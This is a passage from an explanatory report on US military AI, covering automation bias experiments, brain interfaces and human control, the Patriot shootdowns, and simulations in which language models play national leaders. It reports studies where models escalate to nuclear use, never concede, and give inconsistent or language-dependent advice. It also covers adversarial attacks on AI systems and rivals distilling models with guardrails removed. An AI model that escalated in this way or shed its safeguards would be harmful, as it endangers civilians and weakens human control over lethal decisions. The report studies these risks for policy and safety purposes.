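The curve is a useful warning about brief training courses, but it measures how often people changed their minds regardless of whether the advice was good or bad, so a low rate isn't necessarily better. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected by chance. It is reasonable for someone who is almost guessing to take advice from a system described as thoroughly tested.

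A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), took into account whether the advice was right. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The researchers' modelled estimates for trials where the advice was wrong were about 8 and 18 per cent.

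The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more reason to trust themselves. But the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this and for background in AI. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was supposedly well tested, which is a sign of calibrated trust. Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

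Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but the true rate could be much lower. They say they looked only at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. Yet their total of 516 trials is close to the number expected for AI advice of any kind, which is about 524 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round). The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting good advice.

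### From the laboratory to combat

The aircraft experiments had a time limit, but nobody was in danger, and fear can change how people treat a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

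Shortage of time also removes the main way a person can improve on the AI's answer, which is by checking it against other information. An operator with 30 seconds might compare the answer with data from a second sensor, but one with two seconds can only accept or reject it. Unless that operator can tell good advice from bad at a glance, the team can't do better than the AI alone.

Enemies also try to deceive both the person and the machine. In the example of the 100 aircraft, the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, so the person could correct the AI on seven of the ten pictures it got wrong. If the enemy disguises its aircraft so well that the person also gets all ten wrong, the individual scores are still 70 and 90, but the best possible team score falls from 97 to 90 because the person can no longer correct any of the AI's mistakes. Laboratory tests rarely include an opponent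 who studies the system and changes tactics to defeat it.

The aircraft experiments gave people immediate feedback during practice. In combat, a crew that fires at a distant radar contact may not learn what it hit for days, if ever. Without that information, people can't easily tell whether they trust the machine too much or too little.

A very reliable system can make this harder, because its mistakes are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an AI system is wrong once in 200 decisions and an operator checks ten a week, they will encounter one mistake every 20 weeks on average, and may not recognise it. Military exercises can provide some of this feedback, because instructors know what each target really was and can plant mistakes for the crew to find.

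## Would brain interfaces keep people in control of fast machines?

DARPA wants brain interfaces for healthy troops largely because it expects machines to fight too fast for people. DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018), which announced the N3 programme for a wearable interface, gives one possible use as helping people "keep pace with the anticipated speed and complexity of future military missions". The argument depends on four claims:

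1. Machines will fight too fast for people to follow with today's tools.
2. Much of the human delay comes from sensing and moving, not from understanding and deciding.
3. A brain interface would be quicker than eyes, hands and voice.
4. A person who responds faster is still exercising judgement.

If any of these is wrong, a headset might still be useful, but it would be a poor way to keep people in control.

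### How little time is there?

DARPA's argument applies to very short moments in combat, such as a dogfight or an automated cyber attack, and not to command in general. When the X-62A met a crewed F-16 nose to nose, the jets were little more than a second apart. Other decisions allow more time. The Golden Dome interceptor would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an Army corps took six weeks to write an operations order even with AI.

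In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people perform at about 10 bits per second, and they expect future machines to work at thousands. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If a brain interface doubled the human rate to 20 bits per second, a machine working at 1,000 would be 50 times as fast as its operator instead of 100 times.

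Zheng and Meister also point out that the organisers of StarCraft tournaments let programs play against people only at a human rate of actions. The Pentagon could slow its own machines in the same way, but an enemy wouldn't agree to do so.

### One choice, timed

Suppose an alarm goes off and an operator has to send one of eight drones. Choosing among eight equally likely options requires three bits of information (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). In laboratory experiments in the 1950s, people who pressed a key to match whichever lamp lit up conveyed about 5 bits a second. At that rate, the operator needs about 600 milliseconds to notice the alarm, choose a drone and press the key.

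A harder decision takes longer because the person first has to understand the situation. The best evidence Zheng and Meister found for this comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A competitor studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and turns the faces from memory. One record solution took 12.78 seconds, and the competitor spent about 5.5 of those studying the cube.

Brain interfaces add their own delay. One type, used to spell out text, flashes the characters in a grid and monitors scalp signals for the brain's response to the character the user wants. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates that choosing one of 36 characters this way takes at least 1.5 seconds, and more realistically 3.

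| Event | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| N3's target for reading from and writing to the brain | 50 or less |
| Choosing one of eight keys when a lamp lights up | About 600 |
| Choosing one of 36 characters with the scalp speller | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Studying a scrambled cube, for a champion | About 5,500 |

The lamp experiments don't show how much of the 600 milliseconds is spent moving the finger. If it is half, which is a generous assumption, a headset that met N3's target would replace those 300 milliseconds with 50. That would cut the operator's response time by 42 per cent, from 600 milliseconds to 350.

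If the operator first has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene, and this takes as long as studying the cube, the decision takes 5.8 seconds with a key and 5.55 with the headset. The headset still saves 250 milliseconds, but that is only 4 per cent of the total.

For a single decision, the headset matters only if the deadline falls within the quarter of a second it saves. It would help more with a long run of quick choices, since 100 of them would take 35 seconds instead of 60. Such runs are the best case for the speed argument, but quick choices among familiar options are also the easiest to hand over to software.

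An interface might also speed up communication from machine to person by sending information straight to the brain. This would bypass the eye, but the brain would still have to make sense of the information. *Artificial Stupidity* gives a figure of up to 100 milliseconds for the brain to process a complex image, and understanding what the image means for a battle takes far longer.

Existing noninvasive devices are nowhere near N3's target. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, found that people managed 0.32 to 0.47 bits a second with the interface and 4.78 to 6.37 with the mouse, which was at least ten times as fast. At 0.4 bits a second, choosing one of eight drones would take about 7.5 seconds, though this is a rough figure because pointing tests count bits slightly differently from lamp tests.

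### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second is the main scientific challenge to the idea that faster links produce faster people. Their simplest example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so with five letters to a word:

2 words × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

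They found similar rates in tasks that need hardly any movement. A scrambled Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying one in 5.5 seconds means taking in 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. If slow hands were the main limit, people would perceive much faster than they act, but the two rates are about the same.

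The exact figure depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. The figures in Zheng and Meister's own table range from about 5 to 50. Even 50 bits a second is tiny compared with the roughly one billion that the senses collect.

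Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thought fingers were too slow for communicating with computers. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" concludes that he would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and could use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

Patients with brain implants have communicated at rates well below the roughly 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. They cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute in 2021, or 1.5 bits a second at one bit per character. Another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute in 2023, which is about 5 bits a second if a word averages five characters. Newer implants may be faster.

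The speech implant was already faster than the average typist, who managed 51 words a minute in a Finnish study of 168,000 people, according to The New York Times (2024). The implant's speed is remarkable for somebody who can't speak, but listeners can comfortably follow ordinary speech at 160 words a minute.

### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". Deciding whether to attack is, or should be, a conscious task, so the argument would apply to it.

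Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics has a commercial reason to object, but he makes a good engineering point. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a police camera. A licence plate number takes up very little data, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read it. Reading a slow decision can likewise require a very detailed recording of the brain.

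He also calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, even when the body is simplified to 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. Someone who wants to move a robotic body as if it were their own therefore needs a much faster link than someone who gives it orders. This is a strong argument for better implants for paralysed people, but a weaker one for DARPA's case, because a commander with a swarm of drones does not need to control every rotor.

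Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, leaves open the possibility that people form plans faster than their behaviour reveals, because all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring real gains at first, by reducing errors and predicting what the user wants. After that, speed would increasingly depend on how quickly the person can form and confirm goals.

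If people can supply only about 10 bits of information a second, the military should use those bits on the choices that matter most. Ten bits are enough to pick one plan out of 1,024, so a carefully designed set of commands could improve control more than extra electrodes would. The F-22 pilot who gave an uncrewed jet broad tactical instructions used those bits well without a brain interface.

### Approving faster without judging better

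Approving or rejecting a strike takes a single bit of information, so even a modest interface could carry several approvals a second. Working out whether the strike is right takes much more information and time. If software proposes 60 targets in a minute and a person needs 5.5 seconds to examine each one, they can examine only ten in that minute. With a headset that registers a response in 350 milliseconds, they could approve all 60 in 21 seconds, and the record would show a human decision for every target, including those they had not examined.

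*Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), a study by the RAND research organisation, questions whether a decision made in time would leave room for moral judgement, even if an interface let people keep up with AI. Commanders might also respond to a faster link by expecting more approvals per minute, which would use up the time saved. People under that pressure would be more prone to automation bias.

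An interface could save more time by acting on signals that appear before a person moves. But Jiang notes that people prepare actions and then cancel them, and that a word can become active in the brain while the person is still choosing among several. A soldier may prepare to fire and then notice a child. A weapon that acts on the preparation removes the soldier's last chance to stop. Asking the soldier to confirm preserves that chance, which for anything lethal is worth losing some of the time saved.

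Devices that write to the brain could also interfere with users' own judgement. Binnendijk and colleagues cite a National Academy of Sciences report which found that electrically disrupting one region of the brain may weaken inhibitions about morally troubling acts. They also ask whether soldiers, who must refuse illegal orders, could refuse one that came from an implant, though they consider such a scenario unlikely in the near or medium term. Emondi expected that success with N3 would raise questions about users' agency and autonomy.

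Human control depends a lot on what the device writes to the brain. An artificial sensation of touch on the arm could warn a pilot of a missile and leave the pilot to decide what to do, though a vibrating wristband could do the same. Reducing a soldier's fear or increasing their aggression changes the person who makes the decision. The military could allow signals that the user can recognise and ban changes to mood during combat, except for medical treatment.

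### What soldiers chose in RAND's game

Binnendijk and colleagues ran a one-day game in July 2018 to see what troops might want from brain interfaces. Military and technical experts planned how to clear a building and respond to an ambush, and could choose from a set of imagined interfaces. They most often chose tools to support decisions, control machines directly and improve physical performance.

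The game assumed the devices worked, so it shows which ideas appealed to a small group, not whether anyone can build the devices. Players were also cautious about handing over lethal force. In the building, many wanted a person with a rifle to do the shooting because they thought a person would show more judgement and be more accountable.

One player said a unit leader would want to know who was "really scared, or dead" without stopping to ask. This suggests that interfaces could also help keep people in control by monitoring their condition. A headset that detected exhaustion could prompt a commander to give an operator fewer drones. This could improve decisions without making anyone faster, and might work with much cruder signals than N3's goals required. The Air Force has also pursued a helmet with cameras that monitor a pilot's workload and stress.

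Binnendijk and colleagues warn that generals could use monitoring to bypass squad leaders, who learn to judge their soldiers' condition over months of working together.

### Consent, removal and responsibility

DARPA brought in independent legal and ethical experts while it was planning N3 and kept them on as the work progressed. It also required research teams to explain how they would identify and handle ethical and legal problems. Consulting them early was sensible, since engineers can change a design more easily than a finished product. But DARPA's announcements describe the experts as advisers and don't mention any power to stop a project.

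Free consent to a brain interface is hard to guarantee in the military, where people are expected to follow orders. Soldiers who are allowed to refuse a device may still fear losing a promotion or their place in the unit. Binnendijk and colleagues report that some ethicists consider even noninvasive brain stimulation inappropriate for military use at present. They suggest a way to raise objections outside the chain of command, like the State Department's dissent channel. A doctor from outside the unit could also obtain consent without telling the commander which soldiers declined. These safeguards help little if a job requires the device, so the military should keep an ordinary control panel available for every task.

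Injured troops have a medical reason to volunteer for brain interface trials, so their consent is easier to defend than a healthy soldier's, provided that their treatment doesn't depend on agreeing to test an enhancement. *Wounds and Vulnerabilities* identifies six medical uses that could help wounded special operations personnel, and argues that scientists who work closely with the military could influence its later use of the technology.

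Removing a device after service may be difficult or dangerous. Zheng and Meister report that the main companies making retinal implants went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A removable headset would avoid this problem, but implants and N3's genetic method would not. Binnendijk and colleagues write that American law makes the Defense Department responsible for disabilities caused by service. They add that losing an enhanced ability might cause psychological harm. Before implanting anything, the department should set aside money for repairs, removal and lifelong care that doesn't depend on the manufacturer staying in business.

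Neural data could reveal much more than a command. Jiang lists fatigue, emotion and attention among the states a detailed recording might detect before the person reports them. An enemy could use such data to find exhausted units, and an employer could use it to decide whom to promote. The safest design would process the signals inside the headset, send out only the confirmed command and delete the rest. The military should also bar the use of neural data in discipline and promotion.

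RAND's experts, playing an enemy trying to attack the devices, thought that electronic warfare units might jam the brain's weak electrical signals. A metal-lined helmet could block the interference, but it would add weight and might limit the wearer's view. An optical sensor such as Firefox's may be harder to jam, although its electronics and radio link would still be exposed. Hacking is more dangerous if the device can write to the brain, because an intruder might cause confusion or disrupt movement. Troops would be safer if their devices only read brain signals and had a physical off switch, and if they also had a radio they still knew how to use.

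Legal responsibility becomes harder to establish when people and machines make a decision together almost instantly. Binnendijk and colleagues contrast the traditional "kill chain", where investigators can trace each step, with a "kill web", where several people contribute to an error and nobody is found culpable. Investigators would need a record of what the system showed the operator, any signals it sent to their brain, what the operator confirmed and how long they had to decide. That record wouldn't need raw neural data, so it could protect most of the operator's privacy.

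It would also show who decided how fast the operator had to work. If a commander gave an operator a third of a second to approve each strike, the operator shouldn't take all the blame for a wrong one.

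## Does the spending make military AI more or less dangerous?

Funding military research can make AI more dangerous by bringing unreliable systems into service early, leading operators to trust them too much, speeding up crises, provoking rivals into spending more, and giving those rivals the methods it produces. It can also make AI less dangerous by paying people to find faults before they cause an accident or an enemy discovers them.

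### Speed before perfection

The Army's new Pathway for Innovation and Technology is meant to turn soldiers' requests into prototypes within months. Chris Manning told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its first principle is "speed is more important than perfection". The other two are that soldiers should try equipment early and that the Army should check for demand before investing on a large scale.

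Early trials can make a system safer. One unit may find in a week a fault that a laboratory would have missed, before anyone depends on the equipment. The danger is that a short trial goes well and the Army takes this as proof. If a system works in all of n independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence:

failure rate < 3 / n (approximately)

Three hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials.

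Three hundred trials may be plenty for a supply robot that stops when it can't determine how to proceed, but they are far too few for a weapon that fires at aircraft. GenAI.mil was fielded quickly, and most of its mistakes do little harm. Michael said that 1.4 million people had used the department's generative AI tools within a few months, up from 80,000. An editor can fix a bad paragraph in a draft, but a mistake in a targeting plan could do serious harm if nobody checks it.

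### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three men. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose computer classifies what the radar detects and can fire automatically. It had been in service for about two decades, so it was not a rushed prototype.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's electronic request for identification got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

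A British board of inquiry into the first case found faults in design and training. The computer's description of a radar-homing missile covered many types from around the world, rather than only those Iraq might have. The crew had practised recognising general threats but not false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not check the alarm against the wider air picture. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software.

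Any one of these faults alone might not have been fatal. A crew that had practised spotting false alarms might have doubted this one, and a crew with a working link could have asked someone else. Because the faults occurred together, nothing stopped a wrong classification from leading to a launch.

The Board also pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries may have had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. If there were five million such chances and the computer erred once in a million, it would have raised five false alarms alongside nine real ones. An operator who trusted it completely would have been wrong about more than a third of the alarms, even though the computer was almost perfect by the usual measure.

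This is a case against automation that people can't check, but it doesn't show that research spending was at fault. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which took research money for new software, displays and training.

### Language models as national leaders

AI could also make a crisis move faster. If each side can find targets and strike sooner, each has less time to check an alarm and more reason to shoot first. Nuclear crises already involve high stress and little time to decide, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). But faster analysis could give leaders more time. If they have an hour to respond and AI cuts the analysis from 40 minutes to 10, they have 50 minutes to think instead of 20, provided nobody uses the time saved to attack earlier.

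Much then depends on the advice the AI gives. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

An early experiment came from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight imaginary countries, all played by the same model, chose among 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each, and scored every action by its severity:

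score = 2ˣ − 4

Here x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike, so peace talks score −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60.

All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. The countries built up their forces even in a scenario where nobody had attacked. In that scenario GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and roughly 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear strike. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. This gap suggests a company's safety training matters a great deal, though all five models are now obsolete.

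Escalation scores also miss some kinds of harm, since an attack on an airfield and an attack on a hospital could both count as violent escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the same design to measure legal and moral risk as well.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

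| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, from King's College London, reports that at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated war games played by AI models. The other side then de-escalated only a quarter of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The models never chose any of the eight forms of concession or surrender available to them, even when they were losing.

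GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 per cent of its games without one. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that time pressure raises the danger, but the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne couldn't fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

The figures for all-out war are weaker evidence. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. But before the accidents, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose the third all-out war deliberately.

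### The same question, five times

The largest test so far used single questions instead of games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) started with 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied which country the model advised and added sentences about the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

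In the escalation scenarios, nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of each model's answers, and nuclear threats made up between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real policy, since several models' answers for China referred to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

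These results look far less escalatory than Payne's, partly because each of his games offered many chances to use nuclear weapons. His games averaged about 31 choices each (329 turns × 2 players ÷ 21 games). If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, independently, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use, about half the share he found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since his models played to win against an opponent that kept escalating.

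In an adviser, inconsistency may be as worrying as aggression. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would have no sign that a second run might give the opposite answer. Running each question several times would be an easy way to reveal the problem, but consistency doesn't guarantee good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

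Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is unknown whether people would have threatened nuclear force less often. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which has an interest in the subject because it has worked on military decision systems for the US government, but the company has published the prompts and answers for others to check.

Even the language of a prompt can change a model's advice on using nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power facing an enemy that couldn't retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The high rates mean little by themselves, because Touchent presented the task as a game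 and made launching the winning move. The difference between languages is the useful finding, because a model that passes a safety test in English might fail it in Korean, which would matter to an alliance that works in both.

### Where does the escalation come from?

Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' training data in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Writers on nuclear strategy have said much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration without the doubts.

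League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from how the wargames are designed. In their own wargame, two nuclear powers found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves, so they can't say which feature made the difference. They estimate that a few hundred runs of a single model could separate the causes, which would cost very little by Pentagon standards.

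If the result is correct, it is only partly reassuring. Military staffs nearly always work towards an assigned objective, so a model that becomes dangerous when it has a goal would be dangerous in normal military use.

A third possibility is that users can fix much of the problem. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Prompting it to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature.

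That conclusion goes further than ten runs per setting can support. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that conceded everything would have scored very well. And if fifty words can make a model calmer, other words can probably make it more aggressive, and a commander who wants bold options may write them.

### Games and command systems

The most common objection to these experiments is that nobody would let a chatbot launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. Leaders have selfish reasons to keep that promise. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch, and that authoritarian rulers are especially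 unwilling to share such power.

Panda and Reddie add that we can learn about models from a game between them, but very little about how people behave in a crisis. A real command system also has staff who argue, allies who call and officers who can refuse orders.

These are good reasons not to read Payne's 95 per cent as a forecast, but taking advice from a model is still risky. Rivera and colleagues worried that officials would come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought, so that in practice the model would make the decisions. Language models used for routine mission analysis can also amplify other information that shapes nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A president might never see the model's output, but still choose from a list of three options after the model had dropped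 a fourth, milder one.

### Does American spending provoke matching spending?

Suppose the United States spends an extra x on military AI and a rival responds by spending r times as much. Then:

gain in the American lead = (1 − r)x

total extra spending = (1 + r)x

If the United States spends $10 billion more on military AI and the rival responds with half as much, the American lead grows by $5 billion and the two countries' combined spending rises by $15 billion. If the rival matches it fully, the lead doesn't grow and combined spending rises by $20 billion. If the rival would have spent the same anyway, r (the rival's added spending per added American dollar) is zero, and the United States would give up the lead by holding back.

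Most of the disagreement about arms races is therefore about r. Those who think American investment provokes China expect r to be high, because Chinese planners see the same budget requests as Congress and have to assume the worst about the drones' purpose. Those who fear restraint expect r to be near zero, because China has its own reasons to want these weapons.

American officials respond to China. Kathleen Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. In May 2026, Senator Slotkin told the Senate hearing that AI was a race like the nuclear one, and that China was about 6 to 12 months behind. Chinese officials probably make the same argument about the United States.

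Public evidence about China's military AI is limited. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), 7.2 per cent more than the year before, but the published figures don't list AI separately. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Chinese purchasing records to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate predates the boom in language models and can't include secret purchases. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and Chinese strategists expect AI to shape both weapons and command.

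This shows that China wants military AI, but not how much of its spending is a response to the United States. China published a national plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, six years before Replicator, so it would probably have made some of this effort anyway. r is likely somewhere between zero and one, and nobody has a good way to narrow that range.

The answer may also depend on the type of spending. Thousands of attack drones threaten a neighbour directly and are fairly easy to copy. Better tests of whether an AI system can recognise a hospital threaten nobody, and the United States would be safer if China copied them.

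Slotkin asked Michael how the country could keep its guardrails and still beat a rival that had none. He replied that it had to stay ahead on chips, power, innovation and investment, and stop the theft of its technology. None of those requires weaker guardrails. Her question assumes that safety slows a military down, but only some tests do, and an army will get little use out of drones it can't trust.

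Agreements could lower the risk for both sides. Presidents Biden and Xi, for example, agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But checking compliance is difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two countries could sign a treaty in good faith and then both take advice from models that undermine it.

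### How methods spread

A country that pays for research doesn't always keep the results to itself. Under department policy, DARPA leaves the publication of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It reviews the senior researchers on these projects for foreign influence, but once they publish, anyone can read the paper. The department can restrict publication of work that is closer to a product.

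Open publication lets outside scientists find mistakes, and university researchers might refuse to take part without it. But a paper on how to coordinate drones with poor radio links is as useful to a foreign army, or eventually to an armed group, as to the Pentagon. The risk is greatest for software, because copying it costs almost nothing.

Rivals can also copy commercial models. Michael told the senators that Chinese developers were "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. He said they then removed the guardrails. He was defending his department's plans and gave no public evidence at the hearing. If he is right, the American lead is worth less than it seems, because the United States would pay for the expensive first version and a rival would have a copy with weaker safeguards within a year.

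### Paying for safer AI

DARPA has funded several programmes to make AI more reliable. The Pentagon's main table of research spending lists DARPA's money by broad subject, so it does not show what any of these programmes cost.

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019, dealt with attacks that fool AI systems. For example, a few stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misread it, though a person would hardly notice them. GARD's researchers released free software for testing systems against such attacks, and by 2024 DARPA was passing some of the results to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

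The programme did not deliver the guarantee in its name. Defences in this field have a poor record, and in 2020 independent researchers broke 13 published ones by designing an attack for each. The programme's shared test tools are still useful because they let developers find out that a defence fails before an enemy does. Attackers can use the same tools, but defenders probably gain more from a wide set of tests because they have to look for every weakness, while an attacker needs only one.

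A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moves the work out of the laboratory. It aims to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to expose their faults. An attacker in the field can combine methods, such as jamming a drone's radio while using camouflage to confuse its camera. The Patriot crew faced several faults at once, and testing each part separately would not have shown the faults' combined effect.

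AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees of when an AI system will perform well. This could go beyond counting successful trials, which is a poor guide to situations that differ from the tests. But a guarantee still depends on its assumptions. A proof that a drone recognises tanks in 99.9 per cent of images like those it trained on does not cover a tank under a new kind of netting.

Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it. For example, striking a lone warship at sea is easier to judge than striking a truck outside a market. Such a scale could help commanders keep machines away from the hardest cases. But it could also make a moral judgement look like an engineering result, so that people accept a score such as 8 out of 10 when they should keep debating.

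DARPA's June 2026 call from the Information Processing Techniques Office includes reducing the risk that machines act against human interests. The call announces multiple awards but states no sum for that purpose. It also names formal methods, mathematical techniques that produce proofs a computer can check, as DARPA's preferred way to make software resilient. These methods work well for precise requirements, such as never opening a valve while a pump is running. They are much harder to apply to human interests, because nobody has defined those precisely enough for such a proof.

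### When assurance speeds up fielding

In the same part of the call, DARPA asks for AI that troops can trust "where and when they need it". Assurance and fielding go together there, and for an understandable reason, since a commander is more willing to use a system that has passed hard tests. But the number of accidents depends on how often people use a system as well as how safe it is:

accidents = uses × accidents per use

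Better assurance can lead to more accidents if it makes the military use a system more often. For example, a system that causes one accident in 1,000 uses will cause about one a year if the military uses it 1,000 times a year. If better assurance cuts the rate to one in 10,000, but the added confidence leads the military to use the system 20,000 times a year, accidents rise to two a year. This can still be an improvement if the system replaces people who made more mistakes, but not if it makes attacks so easy that commanders order many more of them.

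Safety work sped up testing on the X-62A, because automatic limits and safety pilots let the Test Pilot School fly unproven software. An uncrewed jet would have no safety pilot aboard, so there would be much less basis for the same confidence.

Assurance research does most to reduce danger when a bad result can delay or cancel a system. If a red team shows that a weapon mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles and the Pentagon still fields it on schedule, the Pentagon has paid to learn about the danger without reducing it. Testers therefore need some independence from the people who promised the delivery date.

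## What rules and checks bind this work?

Most rules on military AI apply to weapons, so a project faces few of them while it is still research. The checks get stricter as the project gets closer to use in combat.

| Stage | Who checks | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Research without volunteers | DARPA's managers and leaders | Technical merit, relevance and price |
| Research on people | An ethics board and a Pentagon reviewer | Risk to the volunteers, and their consent |
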